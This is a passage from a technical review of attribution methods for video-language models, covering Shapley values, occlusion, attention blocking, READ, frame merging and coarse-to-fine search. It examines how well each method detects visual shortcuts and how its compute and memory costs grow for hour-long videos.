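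Blanking the video gave mixed evidence that VideoLLaMA3 is an exception. On EgoSchema, it lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points for both VideoLLaMA3 and LLaVA-Video, although VideoLLaMA3's modality contribution was twice as high. On LVBench, it lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 20 points and LLaVA-Video's by only seven. One question changes accuracy by about two points in these samples, so small differences mean little.

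Even when a model uses the video properly, the video need not get one third of the credit, because the options will always matter a lot when the output is an option's letter. Removing the question gives better evidence of a shortcut. On EgoSchema, LLaVA-Video's accuracy was 76% without the question and 72% with it. The model could apparently just pick the option that best matched the video.

### A card that scored near zero

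Some individual maps are harder to explain away. The answer to one HD-EPIC question was the jack of spades, but none of VideoLLaMA3's 16 highest-scoring frames showed the card. The model did receive one frame that showed it, and that frame's score was close to zero.

Dilution would explain this only if several frames had shown the card. The model may have overlooked the card, or the estimate for that frame may be wrong. Blanking only that frame and rerunning the model would help distinguish between these explanations. In an EgoSchema example about a cup of water, frames showing the cup even had negative scores.

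Pollard and Wray also asked Google's Gemini to rank the frames by importance for each question, and its rankings barely correlated with the Shapley rankings. They conclude that the models often focus on irrelevant frames. However, Gemini's ranking shows which frames ought to matter, and noisy Shapley estimates would also produce a low correlation.

The frame scores do contain some information. Blanking every frame with a negative score raised VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 12 points on EgoSchema and 15 on HD-EPIC, while blanking the frames with positive scores lowered it by 6 and 8 points, respectively. The gains are inflated, as in Price and Damen's test, because choosing which frames to blank required the correct answer.

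### Adding answer options

Pollard and Wray then added five to 20 wrong options from other questions. As they added more, the per-feature contribution of the options fell, while that of the video and the question rose. They suggest that longer lists of options make models rely more on the video.

Some of this is dilution again, because adding options spreads the attribution over more words. With ten extra options of ordinary length, VideoLLaMA3's per-feature contribution from video on EgoSchema would rise from about 0.13 to 0.18 even if all three modality contributions stayed the same.

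The accuracy figures are better evidence. Blanking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema from 70% to 44% with the original five options, and from 68% to 28% with ten more. Fewer lucky guesses account for part of the larger drop, because guessing succeeds 20% of the time with five options and 7% with 15. On LVBench, the loss from blanking the video shrank from 20 points to 15 when options were added, so adding options doesn't reliably increase a model's dependence on video.

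### Measuring the pull of the text-only answer

A large text contribution can be legitimate, since a model has to use the question. In November 2026, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measured something more specific, which is how far each part pulls the answer towards the one the model would give from the text alone. For a set S of image regions and question words, the value that the parts share is

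v(S) = D(text-only answer, answer with nothing) − D(text-only answer, answer with S)

where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities. A part with a positive Shapley value moves the answer towards the text-only one, and a part with a negative value moves it away. If T is the average value of the question words and I that of the image regions, the language prior bias is

LPB = T − [ln(1 + e⁻ᴵ) − ln 2]

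The bracket is zero when the image has no effect on average. It grows when the image moves the answer away from the text-only answer, and this lowers the LPB.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine models on images that contradict common sense, each paired with a statement to judge true or false. They pooled 7,578 answers and sorted them by LPB. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time.

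Much of this result comes from the benchmark's design. Its images contradict what the text suggests, so an answer close to the text-only one will usually be wrong. On two datasets of ordinary photographs, the corresponding figures for Qwen3-VL-8B were only 63.1% and 64.0%.

The researchers also fine-tuned eight models with a penalty on LPB, using the four-pass calculation with the image and the question as the two parts. On average, the models scored 4.5 points higher on the benchmark than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight improved. This suggests that reliance on the text was causing some of the errors.

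All these results are for single images and yes/no questions. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues expect the method to carry over to video but report no video results. On video, it would have the dilution problem, because I is an average over the visual parts. Adding redundant frames would bring I closer to zero and raise the LPB, even if the model used the video just as much as before.

### Blocking attention inside the model

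Attribution to the input shows which frames and words mattered, but not whether the model combined them. Researchers can test whether it did by blocking attention between chosen tokens and measuring how the answer changes. They set the score for a pair of tokens to minus infinity before the transformer turns scores into attention weights. The pair's weight becomes zero, so no information passes from one token to the other in that layer. This test requires access to the model's internals.

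Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, applied this to a LLaVA-NeXT model that they had fine-tuned on video, using questions about motion and order that it had answered correctly. When they blocked attention between frames in the first half of the layers, accuracy fell by between 18% and 61%, depending on the task. In one case, the model switched from correctly answering that a purple sphere moved right to answering that it moved left. The researchers also blocked attention between frames in nine layers at a time. In the early and middle layers, this lowered the probability of the fine-tuned model's answer on every task, but it had little effect on most tasks in the original model, which had been trained only on images. Blocking attention between frames can therefore reveal whether a model compares them, which a frame-by-frame map could miss.

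Questions that require less comparison give a different result. Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested four models on three general benchmarks in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*. Blocking attention between frames in every layer barely lowered accuracy. Preventing the text from using the video lowered it much more, but the models still kept 48% to 70% of their original accuracy. Guessing accounts for some of this. The 48% was for LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, where it corresponds to about 28% accuracy, and guessing gives 20%.

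Blocking can also show how information moves through a model. In Kim and colleagues' model, it passed from the frames to the question and options in the early and middle layers, and from there to the position where the answer begins. Testa and colleagues found that video information entered the prompt mainly through the options. On their spatial pairs, blocking the video from the whole prompt changed 26% of Qwen2.5-VL's choices, while blocking it from only the question changed 8%. But their question was always an instruction to choose the correct description, so it didn't specify what to find in the video. In Kim and colleagues' tasks on counting objects and judging their direction, the information did pass through the question first.

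These routes make attention maps harder to interpret. Shi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Matters*, found that preventing the answer position from using the frames directly had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-VL. A map of the attention from that position to the frames would therefore show a route that barely affects the answer.

The last frame can also receive credit for earlier evidence. Shi and colleagues gave the model eight frames, which it merged into four time steps, and in a few layers they let the question use only one step at a time. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than eight points when the question could use only the first step, but usually by less than two when it could use only the last. Since tokens attend only to earlier ones, the last step can gather evidence from the whole clip. An attention map might therefore highlight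 the last frame when the decisive event came much earlier. Removing frames from the input avoids this, because it removes the evidence before the model can pass it on.

Blocking has a problem similar to that of filler, because the model wasn't trained with such gaps. In *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion* (2026), the Keye-Video Team tested blocking on five Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL models, using 160 of the hard questions from Video-Index. Isolating every frame from the other frames and the text in all layers left 49% to 72% of the answers unchanged. Accuracy with the video was only 7.5% to 20%, so many of these answers were already wrong.

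For Qwen3-VL 8B, isolating the frames in all 36 layers left 71.9% of the answers unchanged, but isolating them in only the first four layers left 60.0% unchanged. The smaller intervention removed less information but changed more answers, and the Keye-Video Team could not determine why. So a changed answer after blocking doesn't always mean the model needed the blocked information.

An auditor can also block access to a suspected shortcut. In LLaVA-NeXT models, *CircuitProbe* (2025) compared blocking the answer position's access to an object with blocking its access to the rest of the video. Blocking the rest did much more damage. The models may have relied on the setting, but the rest of the video usually contains far more tokens than the object, and those tokens may already carry information about the object from earlier layers. A fairer test would block equal numbers of tokens, starting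 from the first layer.

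## Estimating how cost grows with video length

The compute needed for one attribution map is roughly the number of passes through the model multiplied by the compute per pass. Both factors can grow with video length. Memory needs a separate estimate, because passes that run one after another can reuse the same memory.

### Counting the passes

The table treats each frame as one part. It compares the 16-frame tennis clip with an hour of tennis at one frame per second (3,600 frames).

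| Method | Passes | Clip | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | 50 + 50 for m = 50 | 50 + 50 |
| Occlusion, K regions | K + 1 forward | 17 | 3,601 |
| Sampled Shapley values, R orders of n parts | R(n + 1) forward | 544 for R = 32 | 115,232 |
| Exact Shapley values, n parts | 2ⁿ forward | 65,536 | A number with 1,084 digits |

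A backward pass scores every pixel at once, so the gradient methods need no extra passes for a longer video, unless integrated gradients needs more steps for its scores to sum to the correct total. Occlusion needs one pass for the unaltered video and one for each region it hides. The exact Shapley calculation takes a lot of computation for 16 frames and is impossible in practice for 3,600.

Sampled Shapley values are possible but slow to compute. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao et al., 2026) computed them with 32 random orders for detectors that find when actions start and end. A typical video in one of its datasets had about 1,260 time steps. Maps for 199 detections took 36.85 hours on one GPU, or about 11 minutes each. The detector used features computed in advance, so no pass through it included the compute-heavy step of encoding the video. Approximations cut the total time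 to 3.03 hours.

Methods that use random masks let the auditor choose the number of passes regardless of the video's length, but the auditor learns less from the same number of masks when the video is longer. When ten of the clip's 16 frames showed the court, a random mask had a one in 1,024 chance of hiding them all. At the same proportion, 2,250 of the hour-long video's frames show the court, and the chance of hiding them all is one in 2²²⁵⁰.

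Removal methods can run their passes in parallel on several GPUs. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### An hour of tennis

At 196 patches per frame, the hour-long video has 705,600 tokens, 225 times as many as the clip. If the auditor hides one patch at a time, or any other region of fixed size, there are also 225 times as many regions to hide. Each pass takes at least 225 times as much computation because the model has to process every token. The hour-long video's map therefore takes at least 225 × 225 = 50,625 times as much computation as the clip's.

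This minimum is about right for a state-space model, which updates a hidden state of fixed size once per token. Full attention costs more because it also compares the tokens in pairs. For L tokens, each a list of d numbers, a standard transformer layer performs roughly

12Ld² + 2L²d

multiplications. The first term is for processing each token separately, and the second is for comparing pairs of tokens and mixing their contents. With d = 768, a common size, one layer needs:

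| Multiplications | Clip | Hour | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens separately, 12Ld² | 22 billion | 5 trillion | 225 times |
| Pairs of tokens, 2L²d | 15 billion | 765 trillion | 50,625 times |
| Total | 37 billion | 770 trillion | About 20,600 times |

Attention accounts for 40% of the computation on the clip and more than 99% on the hour-long video. Because the hour-long video also needs 225 times as many passes, its occlusion map takes about 4.6 million times as much computation as the clip's.

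Few models would process the hour of video this way. With TimeSformer's divided attention, each patch would need 3,798 comparisons instead of 705,601. Models that use full attention in only some layers, such as Qwen3.5-9B, still have a quadratic term, though a smaller one.

### Why backward passes need so much memory

A forward pass can discard most of a layer's values once it has computed the next layer. A backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it needs values from the forward pass. The slope of a ReLU, for example, is 1 if its input was positive and 0 if negative. The gradient through an attention layer depends on the attention weights and the contents of the tokens. The software therefore has to store values from every layer until the backward pass reaches them.

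For the hour of tennis, storing one list of 768 four-byte numbers per token takes 2.2 GB. A forward pass can reuse that space from layer to layer, but a backward pass needs the lists from all 12 layers, which take at least 26 GB. In practice it needs considerably more, because each layer produces several such lists per token.

Attention maps have a different memory problem, because rollout uses the full table of attention weights from each layer. For the hour-long video, a single table of two-byte numbers would take about 1 TB, and each layer has one table per head. Current attention software avoids storing these tables by computing them in small blocks, which keeps memory use manageable even though the computation remains quadratic. But Eyzaguirre, Wu and Niebles (2026) point out in *Linear Scaling Video VLMs for Long Video Understanding* that such software typically doesn't output the weights.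 An auditor who wants them may have to use slower code that needs more memory.

An attribution method can make memory use grow quadratically with video length even in a state-space model. One existing method rewrites the model's running summary as a table of interactions between all pairs of tokens. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) calculated in *READ* that, for a version of the state-space classifier VideoMamba, these tables would take 1.3 TB for 16 frames and 5.3 TB for 32, so they left the method out of their comparison.

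### Measured time and memory

Trędowicz and colleagues measured the cost of several other methods on VideoMamba-M, the largest of the three versions they tested, using one RTX 4090 GPU. Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, and MambaLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for state-space models. READ, their own method, calculates each token's contribution to the model's final hidden state during a forward pass.

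| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 1 | 0 | 37 ms | 0.51 GB |
| Layer-CAM | 1 | 1 | 231 ms | 6.17 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 16 | 16 | 2,054 ms | 5.98 GB |
| MambaLRP, released code | 1 | 1 | 19,844 ms | 6.59 GB |
| MambaLRP, optimised code | 1 | 1 | 180 ms | 7.52 GB |
| READ | 1 | 0 | 162 ms | 3.97 GB |
| READ, one layer at a time | 1 | 0 | 209 ms | 0.57 GB |

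The paper gives conflicting times for READ. Its main text gives 88 ms on VideoMamba-M, but the full cost table in the appendix shows that this figure is for the smaller VideoMamba-S. A shorter table in the main text lists 125 ms on VideoMamba-M, which excludes the 37 ms ordinary forward pass. The times above are the totals from the full table.

The number of passes doesn't reliably predict running time when the code differs. The two versions of MambaLRP follow the same rule and produce practically the same maps, but the released code takes 110 times as long as the optimised version because it processes the tokens one by one in a slow loop. READ needs no backward pass, yet it is only slightly faster than the optimised MambaLRP, and the version that works one layer at a time is slower.

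Integrated gradients took about nine times as long as Layer-CAM but needed no more memory, because each step can reuse the previous step's memory. All methods with a backward pass used at least 5.9 GB, compared with 0.51 GB for classification alone. READ's low-memory version can discard each layer's values as soon as it has added up that layer's contributions, so it needed only 0.06 GB more than classification.

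These measurements allow a rough estimate for the hour of video, assuming that they were made on 16-frame clips, the length used for two of the paper's three datasets, and that time and memory grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The optimised MambaLRP would take about 40 seconds but need almost 1,600 GB on top of the forward pass, so an 80 GB GPU would run out of memory at about 180 frames, or three minutes of video. Integrated gradients would take under eight minutes and need over 1,200 GB. READ's low-memory version would take 47 seconds and need roughly 13 GB extra.

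Occlusion would need little memory, but hiding one patch at a time would take about two minutes for the clip and 68 days for the hour-long video. On long videos, therefore, memory mainly limits backward methods, while time mainly limits removal methods. The estimated times may be somewhat high, because part of the time for a short clip is fixed overhead. The two smaller versions of VideoMamba both take 21 ms to classify a clip, although one is much larger.

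### The forward cost of current models

Video-language models are far larger than VideoMamba. Gao, Zheng and Ren (2026), in *Elephant in the Fridge*, timed three of them on one A800 GPU with videos from LongVideoBench, sampled at one frame per second. The table groups the videos by maximum length.

| Model | Up to 15 s | Up to 1 min | Up to 10 min | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour, with video loading | Peak memory, up to 1 hour |
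|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.8 s | 3.0 s | 14.3 s | 17.9 s | 71.8 s | 30.6 GiB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 s | 3.5 s | 18.2 s | 22.5 s | 76.4 s | 41.5 GiB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.9 s | 6.5 s | 33.8 s | 35.8 s | 55.4 s | 74.6 GiB |

The largest model received at most 224 frames because more would not fit in memory, which is also why its videos loaded faster. For the two smaller models, the time rose by only about a quarter between the last two groups, which suggests they had reached an input limit too.

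For the longest videos, Qwen3.5-9B's computation took 22.5 seconds and everything else, mostly reading and decoding the video, took 54 seconds. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) also found that decoding takes longer than the model's computation on long clips. An auditor can decode the video once and keep the frames, so only the model's time grows with the number of passes. At 22.5 seconds per pass, a Shapley map with Pollard and Wray's 5,000 samples would take 31 hours.

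Published times per question can greatly understate how long a pass takes. In *VideoJev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B took 1.36 seconds per question on the LVBench benchmark, using a faster H200 GPU. But LVBench has about 15 questions per video, and the researchers processed each video only once and divided the time among its questions, so the total was about 20 seconds per video. A removal method can't reuse processing in this way, because altering a frame changes the model's internal values for everything after it. Each pass can also take much longer if the model reasons at length before answering. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-4B took 145 seconds per question in its reasoning mode.

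The computation needed can also grow faster than the number of frames. In *VideoBrain* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B took 5.1 seconds with 32 frames and 90.4 seconds with 256, so eight times as many frames took almost 18 times as long. Eyzaguirre and colleagues extrapolated the computation used by the InternVL3 models to an hour of video. They estimated that after about 1,800 frames, an eight-billion-parameter model with a fixed-size memory would need less computation than a one-billion-parameter model with full attention.

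A language model also stores information about every video token while it writes its answer. This key/value cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The formula in *SlotNarrative* (2026) gives 56 KiB per token for Qwen2-7B, so the hour's 705,600 tokens would take about 40 GB. A backward pass would need far more memory because it also has to keep many other values.

A longer answer can multiply the computation further. One backward pass can explain the total log-probability of an answer, but a separate map for each word or reasoning step needs its own pass. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this on single images in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. With a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation took 2.6 seconds for every ten tokens of output, while reading the attention weights took 0.02 seconds. At the slower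 rate, maps for a 1,000-token answer about one image would take over four minutes, and they also found that the computation per token rises as the answer gets longer.

### What sampling hides

Giving the model fewer frames avoids most of these costs. *KeyRec* (Chen, Rong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 frames from each video in its main tests on long videos. The hour of tennis would then take 12,544 tokens, only four times as many as the clip. The sampled frames would be 56 seconds apart, and the other 3,536 frames would have no score, which is different from a score of zero. A temporal profile drawn as a continuous line would wrongly suggest that those frames had scores.

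The court would be in nearly every sampled frame, but a particular one-second stroke would have only about one chance in 56 of appearing, and then only as a single still. Even a model that had learned to recognise strokes might have to rely on the court. A map that highlights the court therefore doesn't show whether the model learned a shortcut or just had no better evidence in the sampled frames. The auditor can find out more by running the model on a short, densely sampled clip of a stroke, preferably one filmed away from a court.

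A model may also answer a question about a brief event wrongly because the event fell between two sampled frames. The map can then show what the model used instead, but not that the evidence was missing. To test for this, one can shift all the sampling times by half a minute and run the model again, which takes one more pass. If the answer changes, it depended on which frames were sampled.

Including more frames can reduce the detail in each one. The models in *VideoJev* received up to 2,048 frames, and the video could use at most 80% of a 262,144-token limit. At 2,048 frames, that leaves about 102 tokens per frame, so the software shrinks the frames to fit. A sponsor's logo that is legible in a short clip may be blurred in the hour-long version, so a saliency map of the long version can't show whether the model would use the logo if it were legible.

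Attribution may require using even fewer frames than ordinary use does. Qwen3.6-27B already needed 74.6 GiB for a forward pass, which leaves almost no room on an 80 GB GPU for a backward pass. An auditor with one such GPU would have to use fewer frames, which might change the model's answer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 40.4% of LVBench questions correctly with 256 frames and 32.3% with 32, according to *VideoBrain*. Before using a map made from fewer frames, the auditor should at least check that the model still gives its original answer. Even if it does, it may have relied on different evidence.

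## Reducing the cost, and what each reduction gives up

An auditor can reduce the computation that attribution needs by skipping the backward pass, scoring fewer parts, estimating effects instead of measuring them, or using only some of the video. Each method assumes something about where the evidence is or how the model combines it. A shortcut that violates the assumption can be missing from the attribution map.

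### READ: contributions to the hidden state

READ needs only one forward pass through VideoMamba, which computes the label from the classification token. One of the model's two runs through the sequence goes backwards and reaches this token last, when the hidden state contains something from every other token. Trędowicz and colleagues unroll the update rule hₛ = Aₛhₛ₋₁ + Bₛxₛ into a sum over the tokens:

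hₙ = Σₛ qₛ, with qₛ = Aₙ × … × Aₛ₊₁ × Bₛxₛ

Here n is the last position, and qₛ is what token s added to the state, after every later step has reduced it. Suppose a court token adds 8, then a racket token adds 3, then a player token adds 1, and each step halves what is already in the state. The final state is 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, and the three terms in the sum are the tokens' exact contributions.

The sum is exact only if A and B stay fixed. VideoMamba computes them from the input, so a token can also affect the output by changing how much of the other tokens the state keeps, an effect READ does not measure.

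READ approximates the step from the hidden state to a label's score. VideoMamba has 24 or 32 layers, called blocks, each with its own hidden state. READ measures how far each token's contribution pushes the classification token towards the label, then adds up the results over all blocks. This treats what an early block adds as if it reached the end unchanged, although later blocks transform it, so the final score is a first-order estimate of the token's effect.

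Each block also has a gate, a set of multipliers applied to the hidden state's output. When Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the model with the gate values from a second clip, the model predicted the second clip's class for about 90% of pairs. READ includes the gate as a fixed multiplier, but the gate's values also depend on the video. If a token affects the label by changing those values, READ gives it no credit for that effect, so it could miss a shortcut that works this way.

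On a clip of "playing tennis", READ's map marked the racket and the striking arm and left the court almost dark. That may be right for this clip, but READ makes such maps more likely by lowering a token's score when its contributions disagree in sign. It multiplies the total by c², where c is the absolute value of the total divided by the sum of the contributions' absolute values. If a court token contributes +5 in one block and −3 in another, its total is 2, c is 0.25 and its final score is 0.125. A racket token with a single contribution of +2 keeps its score of 2. An auditor looking for shortcuts should also compute the map without this correction, which takes no extra pass.

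Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with MambaLRP and integrated gradients. The table gives the insertion result minus the deletion result for VideoMamba-S, so higher is better. COIN is a dataset of instructional videos.

| What the test hides and restores | Dataset | READ | MambaLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | Something-Something v2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
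| Whole frames | Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.074 |
| Whole frames | COIN | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.138 |
| Patches within each frame | Something-Something v2 | 0.364 | 0.451 | 0.205 |
| Patches within each frame | Kinetics-400 | 0.433 | 0.536 | 0.236 |
| Patches within each frame | COIN | 0.467 | 0.564 | 0.250 |
| Patches anywhere in the clip | Something-Something v2 | 0.390 | 0.474 | 0.217 |
| Patches anywhere in the clip | Kinetics-400 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.245 |
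| Patches anywhere in the clip | COIN | 0.547 | 0.610 | 0.265 |

MambaLRP did better than READ in every test that involved patches. READ did better at ranking frames on Kinetics-400 and COIN, except with the smallest version of VideoMamba. MambaLRP is the better choice for finding out whether a classifier relies on the court or the player, if the GPU has enough memory for it.

The localisation results are also mixed. COIN annotates when each step of a procedure takes place. READ's highest-scoring frame fell inside the annotated step in 53% to 59% of 300 clips, depending on the model's size, compared with 47% to 50% for MambaLRP. A randomly chosen frame would fall inside the step about half the time, so READ's advantage is modest. On Something-Something v2, where people had drawn boxes around hands and objects, MambaLRP's highest score in a frame fell inside a box 90% of the time, compared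 with 81% for READ and 70% for a map that always marks the centre. However, READ placed a larger share of its positive attribution inside the boxes, at 86% compared with 81% for MambaLRP.

All these clips had 16 or 32 frames, so READ's accuracy on an hour of video is unknown.

### Merging frames into groups

MoCKEFA reduces the number of parts by merging neighbouring frames before it computes Shapley values. Wijayasingha uses the model's output to choose which frames to merge. The output measure is the margin, the top label's score minus the average score of the next three.

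The algorithm starts with the first two frames. It replaces both with copies of frame 1, then both with copies of frame 2, and keeps whichever version lowers the margin less. If the drop is below a threshold, the two frames form a group, and the frame copied in that version becomes its keyframe. The algorithm then tries to add frame 3 by replacing all three frames with copies of either the current keyframe or frame 3. When the drop reaches the threshold, it closes the group and starts the next one from the first unused frame.

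One of Wijayasingha's examples divides a 16-frame clip into five groups: frames 0 to 4, frames 5, 6 and 7 on their own, and frames 8 to 15. Exact Shapley values take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model evaluations for 16 frames, but 2⁵ = 32 for five groups. Forming the groups takes another 30, because each of the 15 frames after the first is tested once, with two evaluations per test. Evaluating the original clip adds one more, for a total of 63, about a thousandth of the full calculation.

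Grouping frames is much less useful for long videos. Grouping the 3,600 frames of the hour of tennis would take 7,199 evaluations, about twice as many as hiding each frame once. These evaluations would also have to run largely one after another, because each depends on the result of the last. If the groups were as short as in the example, there would be about 1,125 of them, still far too many for exact Shapley values. Wijayasingha acknowledges that the grouping takes a lot of computation.

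With a threshold of 1%, clips from UCF101 averaged 3.7 keyframes, and 98.0% of the clips kept their predicted label. Clips from Something-Something v2 averaged 5.9 keyframes, but only 89.4% kept their predicted label. For the other 10.6%, the map explains a prediction that the model didn't make on the original clip. This can happen despite the strict threshold because the algorithm tests each group with the rest of the clip intact, so small changes can add up when it merges every group at once.

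Testing the groups separately also has the same problem with repeated evidence as occlusion. In the tennis clip with ten court frames, the algorithm could replace one court frame after another with a close-up of the crowd. Running the merged clip once before computing the Shapley values would show whether the model still predicts the same label.

The grouped maps did better in Wijayasingha's removal tests, which removed keyframes in order of importance and averaged the model's confidence along the way. On UCF101, removing the most important keyframes first gave an average confidence of 0.638 with exact grouped Shapley values and 0.663 with frame-level Shapley values, compared with 0.690 for a random order (lower is better). But the tests ran on the merged clips, and each group's frame-level score was the average of its frames' scores, not their sum. In the earlier example with ten court frames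 and one racket frame, averaging would rank the racket above the court, although the court frames contribute far more in total.

Suppose a watermark appears in one frame of a five-frame group. If the court already makes the classifier confident, replacing the watermarked frame with a clean one barely changes the margin, and the watermark may vanish from the merged clip. If the watermark does raise the margin, the algorithm tends to choose that frame as the keyframe and copies the watermark into all five. The threshold doesn't prevent this because it only limits drops in the margin. The map then makes evidence from one frame look as if it were in all five, and an auditor can't tell whether the court or the watermark produced the group's high score.

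Hiding each of the original five frames in turn would take only five more passes and might separate the two cues. Frames that look the same to a person can have different effects on a model. In an example from *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, nearly identical frames got very different Shapley values, though noisy estimates could also explain the difference.

### Scoring only a window, along a soft path

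Lan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for Shapley values in detectors that locate actions in time. Such a detector makes predictions at several time resolutions, and each prediction depends mainly on nearby time steps, so they score each time step in a window around the prediction separately and treat all the others as a single part, called the context unit.

For a prediction at position p and a resolution with s time steps per position, the window contains every step t for which

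|t + ½ − (p + ½)s| ≤ hs

where h sets the width. In the paper's small example, a 16-step video with s = 4, p = 2 and h = 1 has a window from step 6 to step 13. That leaves eight steps and the context unit, so each random order takes ten forward passes instead of 17. With 32 orders, the total falls from 544 to 320.

The window helps less with long actions. In one of the two detectors, it covers 41 steps at the finest resolution but 1,280 at the coarsest, more than the 1,260 steps of a typical video in one of the datasets. For wide windows, Lan and colleagues use a soft path, which fades the steps in by random order, each starting before the previous ones have finished, instead of restoring them one at a time. They add up gradients along the path, as in integrated gradients. Each order takes 101 gradient evaluations, however many steps the window has. The final method uses whichever calculation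 is faster for each prediction.

The table shows results for that detector's class scores. The correlation is between the total attribution of a block of neighbouring steps and the change in the score when the block is removed. All values except hours are multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 61.2 | 39.8 | 62.4 | – |
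| All steps, one at a time | 62.7 | 43.4 | 68.4 | 36.85 |
| Window, one at a time | 62.9 | 43.7 | 68.3 | 5.99 |
| Window, soft path | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 3.87 |
| Window, faster of the two | 63.1 | 43.8 | 68.3 | 3.03 |

The shortcuts in the calculation barely reduced accuracy here. They did more harm when the output was an action's start or end time. On a dataset of kitchen videos, the soft path lowered the correlation by 2.5 to 3.0 points.

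These results depend on choosing the window from the detector's architecture. One of the two detectors can't use anything outside its window, so the context unit can't contain a hidden cue. The other also averages information over the whole video, so a cue anywhere can affect its result. When the method restores steps one at a time, it divides the context unit's score equally among its steps. If a sponsor's logo outside a 41-step window contributed 0.30 to the score in a 1,260-step video, each of the 1,219 outside steps would get about 0.00025. The logo would be invisible in the map, although the unit's total would still be 0.30. An auditor should check that total before dividing it and, if it is large, split the unit further. A video-language model with full attention has no such natural window.

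The map also loses spatial detail, because its time steps are precomputed features of short stretches of video. It can show when the evidence occurred, but not whether it came from the court or the player.

Using one map to explain several outputs would save more time, but Lan and colleagues found evidence against this. When they replaced steps next to an action's boundary, the class map predicted the change in the class score fairly well, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.75. Its correlations with the shift in the boundary were between −0.27 and 0.07. A detector can therefore use different evidence to classify an action and to time it, so a class map could miss a shortcut in the timing.

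### Estimating effects from attention

In April 2026, Kang and colleagues proposed training a small estimator to predict a map for every step of a model's reasoning. The estimator uses attention weights the model has already computed, so each step doesn't need a separate pass.

Their method first divides an image into 16 to 128 regions, using features from a separate vision network, DINOv3. To create training data, it blocks the model's attention to random sets of regions and measures how much the log-probability of the model's own output drops. The estimator then learns one weight for each attention head, 1,152 in all for Qwen3-VL-8B. A region's estimated effect is

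effect = Σ (weight of head × average attention from that head to the region)

with the sum running over all heads in all layers. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 sets of blocked regions each, or 64,000 masked passes, and took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. After that, the estimator needs no extra passes through the model. It took 0.024 seconds for every ten tokens of output, about a hundredth of the time that layer-wise relevance propagation needed.

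On Qwen3-VL-8B, the estimator's ranking of regions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, compared with 0.71 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.40 for plain attention. Random scores reached 0.31 instead of the expected value of about zero, so the measure seems to inflate every method's score. The estimator still did far better than plain attention, which suggests that attention weights are informative once the estimator has learned which heads matter.

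The estimator learns only from examples that the model answered correctly. When the model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the estimator's accuracy dropped about a fifth of the way through that reasoning. This is a serious weakness for an audit, since shortcuts often show up in wrong answers. Like LIME, the estimator also adds up separate effects, so it can miss combinations of regions and repeated evidence.

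Small cues are also a problem, because DINOv3 may put a watermark in the same region as the court behind it, and the two then share one score. Kang and colleagues can use DINOv3's attention to spread a region's score over its patches and make a finer map, but the detail inside a region then shows what stands out to DINOv3 rather than what the audited model used.

Kang and colleagues tested only still images and left video to future work. On video, direct attention from the answer to the frames can be a poor guide, since Shi and colleagues found that blocking it hardly affected Qwen2.5-VL. The attention weights would also need more storage. For the hour of tennis, with 705,600 tokens, 1,152 heads and two bytes per weight, they would take up 1.6 GB for each output token unless the software averaged them within regions as it computed them.

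### Searching from coarse to fine

Another option is to score long segments first and examine only the important ones in more detail. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) does this with Shapley values on images. It splits an image into quarters, scores them with 16 evaluations, and splits again only the quarters that score above a threshold. It splits a sequence into halves instead, and scoring them takes four evaluations.

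*LongVideo-R1* (2026), a system that searches long videos to answer questions, uses a similar tree. The tree has three levels of splits and ends in 16-second segments. An hour has 225 of these, so each split produces about six segments (6³ = 216). The table shows how many passes an auditor would need to hide one segment at a time on such a tree, including one pass for the unaltered video.

| Search | Passes |
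|---|---|
| One segment in every six is important | 1 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 19 |
| Two in every six are important | 1 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 43 |
| All are important | 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 |
| No tree, hiding each of the 216 shortest segments | 217 |

The search saves the most passes when the evidence is in one place, as with a logo that appears for ten seconds. It works less well for a tennis court that appears throughout the hour. If any court frame is enough for the model to predict "playing tennis", hiding one ten-minute segment changes nothing, so the search stops at the first level and finds no evidence. If the auditor instead tests each segment with the rest of the video hidden, every segment is enough, and the search has to continue inside all of them. Exact Shapley values for the six ten-minute segments would take 64 passes and divide the credit equally, correctly showing that the evidence is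 in every segment.

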